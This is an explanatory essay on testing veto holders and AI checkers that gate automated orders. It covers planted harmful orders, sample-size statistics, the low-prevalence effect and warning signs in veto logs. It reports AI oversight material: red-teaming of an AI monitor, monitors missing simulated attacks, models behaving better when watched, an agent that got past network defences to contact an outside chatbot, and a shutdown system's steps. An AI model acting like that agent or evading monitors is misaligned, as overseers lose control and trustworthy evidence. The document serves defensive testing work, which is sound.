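A company can't tell from ordinary work how many harmful orders a veto holder misses, because nobody labels an order as harmful when it goes through. It can measure this by planting orders that it already knows are harmful or sound. The results give estimates of d, the chance that the holder vetoes a harmful order, and f, the chance that it vetoes a sound one.

For the dormant accounts, the test could run as follows:

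1. People who didn't design the gate write a set of harmful orders and a set of sound ones that resemble them. For example, they pair an order to delete accounts with unspent credit with an order to delete accounts whose credit the company has refunded.
2. They send the orders through the normal chain, mixed with real work, without telling the veto holders which ones they planted.
3. If a planted order gets past the last veto holder, software runs it on a copy of the database, so that a miss does no damage.
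4. The software records who vetoed each order, the reason, the delay and any override.
5. The testers also send the harmful orders straight to each veto holder.
6. They repeat the test after every change of model, instructions or permissions.

Testing each holder directly matters because one holder can hide another's faults. If the executors stop 240 of 300 harmful orders, only 60 reach the gate. Even if the gate blocks all 60, its true miss rate could be almost 5%.

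The testers also need to read the gate's reasons for blocking an order. If they planted unspent credit and the gate blocked the order because the backup service was down, they should count that order as missed, because the gate would probably let the same order through the next day.

Outsiders often find faults that a system's designers overlook. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists external attack teams and rewards for reported bugs among the ways to test safeguards. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

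### How many orders a test needs

If a veto holder blocks all of 300 planted harmful orders, the company can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%, because a holder that missed 1% of such orders would have only a 4.9% chance of blocking 300 in a row (0.99^300). The number of planted orders needed to support a lower rate with the same confidence is roughly three divided by that rate. If the holder misses one order, the number needed rises by more than half.

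| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful orders needed with no misses | Harmful orders needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An AI enforcer can get through 3,000 orders quickly. A person who spent eight seconds on each would need almost seven hours, and would probably suspect that something was going on.

Most veto holders will miss some harmful orders, and the test then gives a range for the true miss rate. The holder in the earlier examples, which catches 80% of harmful orders, would miss about 60 of 300, and a tester could infer from this that its true miss rate is probably between 16% and 25%. Smaller tests give much wider ranges. Anthropic found a 17% miss rate with 52 dangerous actions, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

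A test after an update can also miss a real decline. If a company tests with 300 harmful orders before the update and another 300 after it, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d from 80% to 70%. Detecting a fall to 75% as reliably would take about 1,100 orders each time.

These calculations assume that the orders are independent. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past an automated monitor ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. The company's overall figure of 50% therefore seems to count an attack as caught if the monitor caught it at least once. A single check would have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average, depending on how often the monitor caught the other 12. The 400 trials also covered only 40 different attacks. Similarly, 30 basic orders that testers reword ten times each may amount to only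 30 independent tests. Blocking all 300 would then rule out only miss rates above about 10%.

Sound orders are easier to collect, because the company can replay old ones that turned out well. If the gate wrongly blocks 6 of 300, its false-veto rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. A fifty-step plan would need a rate below 0.04%, and to show that, the company would have to replay about 7,500 sound orders without a false veto.

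### Planted orders and real ones

Results from planted orders apply only to orders that resemble them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match real use. When OpenAI's staff began using a model that could work alone for long periods, it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. The company paused access, built new tests from those incidents, and replayed a small set of past cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

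Replaying past incidents makes a test more realistic, but it covers only the kinds of harm that someone has already noticed, so a company should test new kinds of harmful orders as well as old incidents. The replays also weren't exact, because the model didn't always repeat its original actions.

A veto holder may also recognise a planted order. The order might come from an unfamiliar account, arrive with a burst of others at midnight or name a customer called "Test One". People tend to take more care when they know someone is testing them, and some AI models behave better when they think humans are watching. Testers can check for clues by asking a colleague or another model to sort planted orders from real ones. If the sorter does better than chance, the planted orders need revising.

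### Why people miss rare harmful orders

People often miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. At those rates, a supervisor who reviewed 100 harmful orders would miss 23 more if such orders were rare than if they were common. If each missed order caused a $500,000 loss, the additional misses would cost $11.5 million.

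Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* points out that radiologists and US airport security officers are also prone to it. One explanation is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. They tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches.

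A forced delay or a second approver may do little to help a supervisor who has stopped expecting bad orders. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also caused more false alarms.

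Many airports show their baggage screeners false threats by having the X-ray machine insert a realistic image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that the screener gets a message after detecting the image, failing to spot it in time, or reporting a threat when the machine hasn't inserted one. The false images make threats more common, and they let the airport measure how many each screener misses.

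Fake threat images have to be realistic, or screeners will learn to spot the fakes instead of real threats. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000), a US Federal Aviation Administration plan, proposed checking the images' realism by comparing screeners' performance on false and real threats. A company could likewise compare performance on planted orders and on harmful orders from its own incident log.

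Planting enough orders to keep people alert may be impractical. If 10 of 10,000 real orders are harmful, adding 100 planted ones raises the harmful share from 0.1% to only 1.1%, about the level at which Wolfe's participants missed 30%. Raising it to 10% would take 1,100 planted orders, which at eight seconds each would take the supervisor nearly two and a half hours to review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with known cases inserted was no better at finding cancers than having two people screen each image. Planted orders are therefore more useful for measuring a supervisor's misses than for preventing them. Sending the supervisor fewer orders, with a larger share of doubtful ones, should prevent more misses.

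### Whether AI checkers have the same weakness

All of these experiments tested people. An AI checker that judges each order in a fresh context has no memory of earlier harmless orders and doesn't get bored, so there is no reason to expect its miss rate to rise just because harmful orders are rare.

Examples of earlier refusals in their context made some models refuse harmless tasks, so a long run of approvals in an AI checker's context could plausibly make it approve harmful ones. If one order in 1,000 is harmful, a checker that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so a developer who rewards accuracy alone during training would also teach it to approve.

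A company can test for the first problem by sending the same harmful orders to the checker twice, once in a fresh context and once after fifty sound orders. If the checker misses more of the harmful orders the second time, the company should clear the checker's context between decisions.

Human supervisors remain vulnerable even when a good AI checker screens orders first. If the checker stops most harmful orders and the supervisor reviews the rest, the supervisor sees even fewer harmful ones.

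### Warning signs in daily use

A company also needs to watch how people and agents use the veto between planted tests. Four patterns deserve investigation, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetoes at all | The holder approves everything, or orders bypass it | Harmful orders are rare and the rules are precise | Plant harmful orders |
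| Every veto ends in an override | The reviewer approves without reading | The vetoes really were false | Have someone else review a sample |
| Most vetoes fall on one planner | The holder is biased, or that planner is faulty | That planner handles the riskiest work | Compare the same type of order across planners, with names hidden |
| Decisions take less time than reading | The holder isn't examining the evidence | The holder saw the material earlier | Record which files the holder opened |

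A lack of vetoes is more suspicious from some holders than from others. A holder that wrongly blocks 2% of sound orders should veto about 20 in every 1,000, so 1,000 orders without a veto would almost certainly mean that something had broken. But if one order in 1,000 is harmful, a holder that catches 80% of harmful orders and never blocks sound ones has a 45% chance of vetoing nothing in 1,000 orders.

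A run of overrides can be correct too. In the earlier example, 96% of the holder's vetoes were false, so a perfect reviewer would have a 14% chance of overriding fifty in a row. A hundred in a row would be much harder to explain, because the chance falls to about 2%.

A quick approval is a useful sign that a person didn't read the record, but an AI model can read a long record in seconds. The log should therefore show whether an AI checker opened the credit balances before it approved the deletion.

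A high number of vetoes is just as hard to interpret. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that frequent stops can mean either careful supervision or poor work earlier in the chain. They recommend recording the reason for each stop, and consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. If a planner withdraws a bad deletion after an executor objects, the veto count doesn't include it.

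### Using or rehearsing the stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody should believe in a power to stop an AI system until someone has used or tested that power under independent observation. They want AI companies to publish the name of the person who decides, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and evidence of such a stop. They also want companies that have never stopped anything to say so.

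The paper also lists 50 older mechanisms for refusing or checking decisions, and groups most of them under three questions. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can say no, such as Toyota's cord. Another 13 concern outside checks, such as auditors, and 10 concern whether checking keeps pace with the work, such as quarantine. The other 13 illustrate either the whole argument or the need for publicity. According to the paper, almost all 50 began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

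The examples make the proposal easier to understand, but they are weak evidence that it would work. Rosenbacke and colleagues say they chose them as illustrations. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in whether the proposal works. A failure they describe better supports their case for using a power as well as holding it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

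An untested stop can be slow, as OpenAI learned in September 2026. During a training exercise, an agent found a gap in the network's defences and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The job still ran for about two and a half hours, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

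In November the company described a replacement in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system called Control Room can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work, and can raise an alarm or pause the job.
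2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which occurs because the software caches earlier permission checks. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs Control Room covers. This is safer than letting the jobs continue, though a fault could interrupt a lot of sound research.

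A company should test a shutdown like Control Room the same way it tests a veto, from the harmful act to the moment the damage ends. The 35 seconds begin only when someone orders the stop. With the same detection and response times as in September, the job would have run for at least 18 minutes. An executor that deletes 20 accounts a second would remove about 22,000 in that time, including 700 in the last 35 seconds. Halting a model's output doesn't necessarily cancel a command that other software is already running, so the test should count the accounts left at the end.

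### A test record for the dormant accounts

The record below shows what a company might write down after testing its permission gate. The names and figures are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | Ana Ruiz, head of customer records |
| Date and reason | 1 December 2026, after a change of planner model |
| Observer | Tom Okafor, internal audit, who doesn't report to Ruiz |
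| Harmful orders | 300: 100 with unspent credit, 100 without a backup, 100 split into batches to exceed the limit |
| Harmful orders vetoed | 297, all for the right reason |
| Missed orders | 3, all split into batches that ran before and after midnight |
| Sound orders vetoed | 6 of 300, all involving test accounts with fictitious balances |
| Delay | Usually 2 seconds, at most 40 |
| Overrides | The supervisor overturned 3 of 30 justified vetoes on appeal |
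| Stop during a deletion | Took 31 seconds, in which the executor deleted 620 accounts from the copy |
| Gate switched off | No deletion went through |
| Decision | No real deletions until the company fixes the running total and the appeal screen |

The overall miss rate is 1%, and the company can be 95% confident that it is below about 2.6%. But all the misses came from the split orders, where the rate was 3% and could be as high as 7.6%. The gate's running total evidently restarted at midnight, so a planner could exceed the limit by placing the rest of an order after midnight.

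Appeals are a bigger problem than the gate. If the supervisor overturns 10% of justified vetoes and the planner appeals every one, about 11% of harmful orders will go ahead. The company should check whether the appeal screen showed the credit balances, and test more appeals, since 30 are too few to measure the overturn rate precisely.

Once the running total is fixed, the testers need to write new split orders, because the gate's designers now know the old ones. If the gate blocks all of 100 new ones, its miss rate for that kind of order is probably below 3%. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, the gate would have to block all of about 300.
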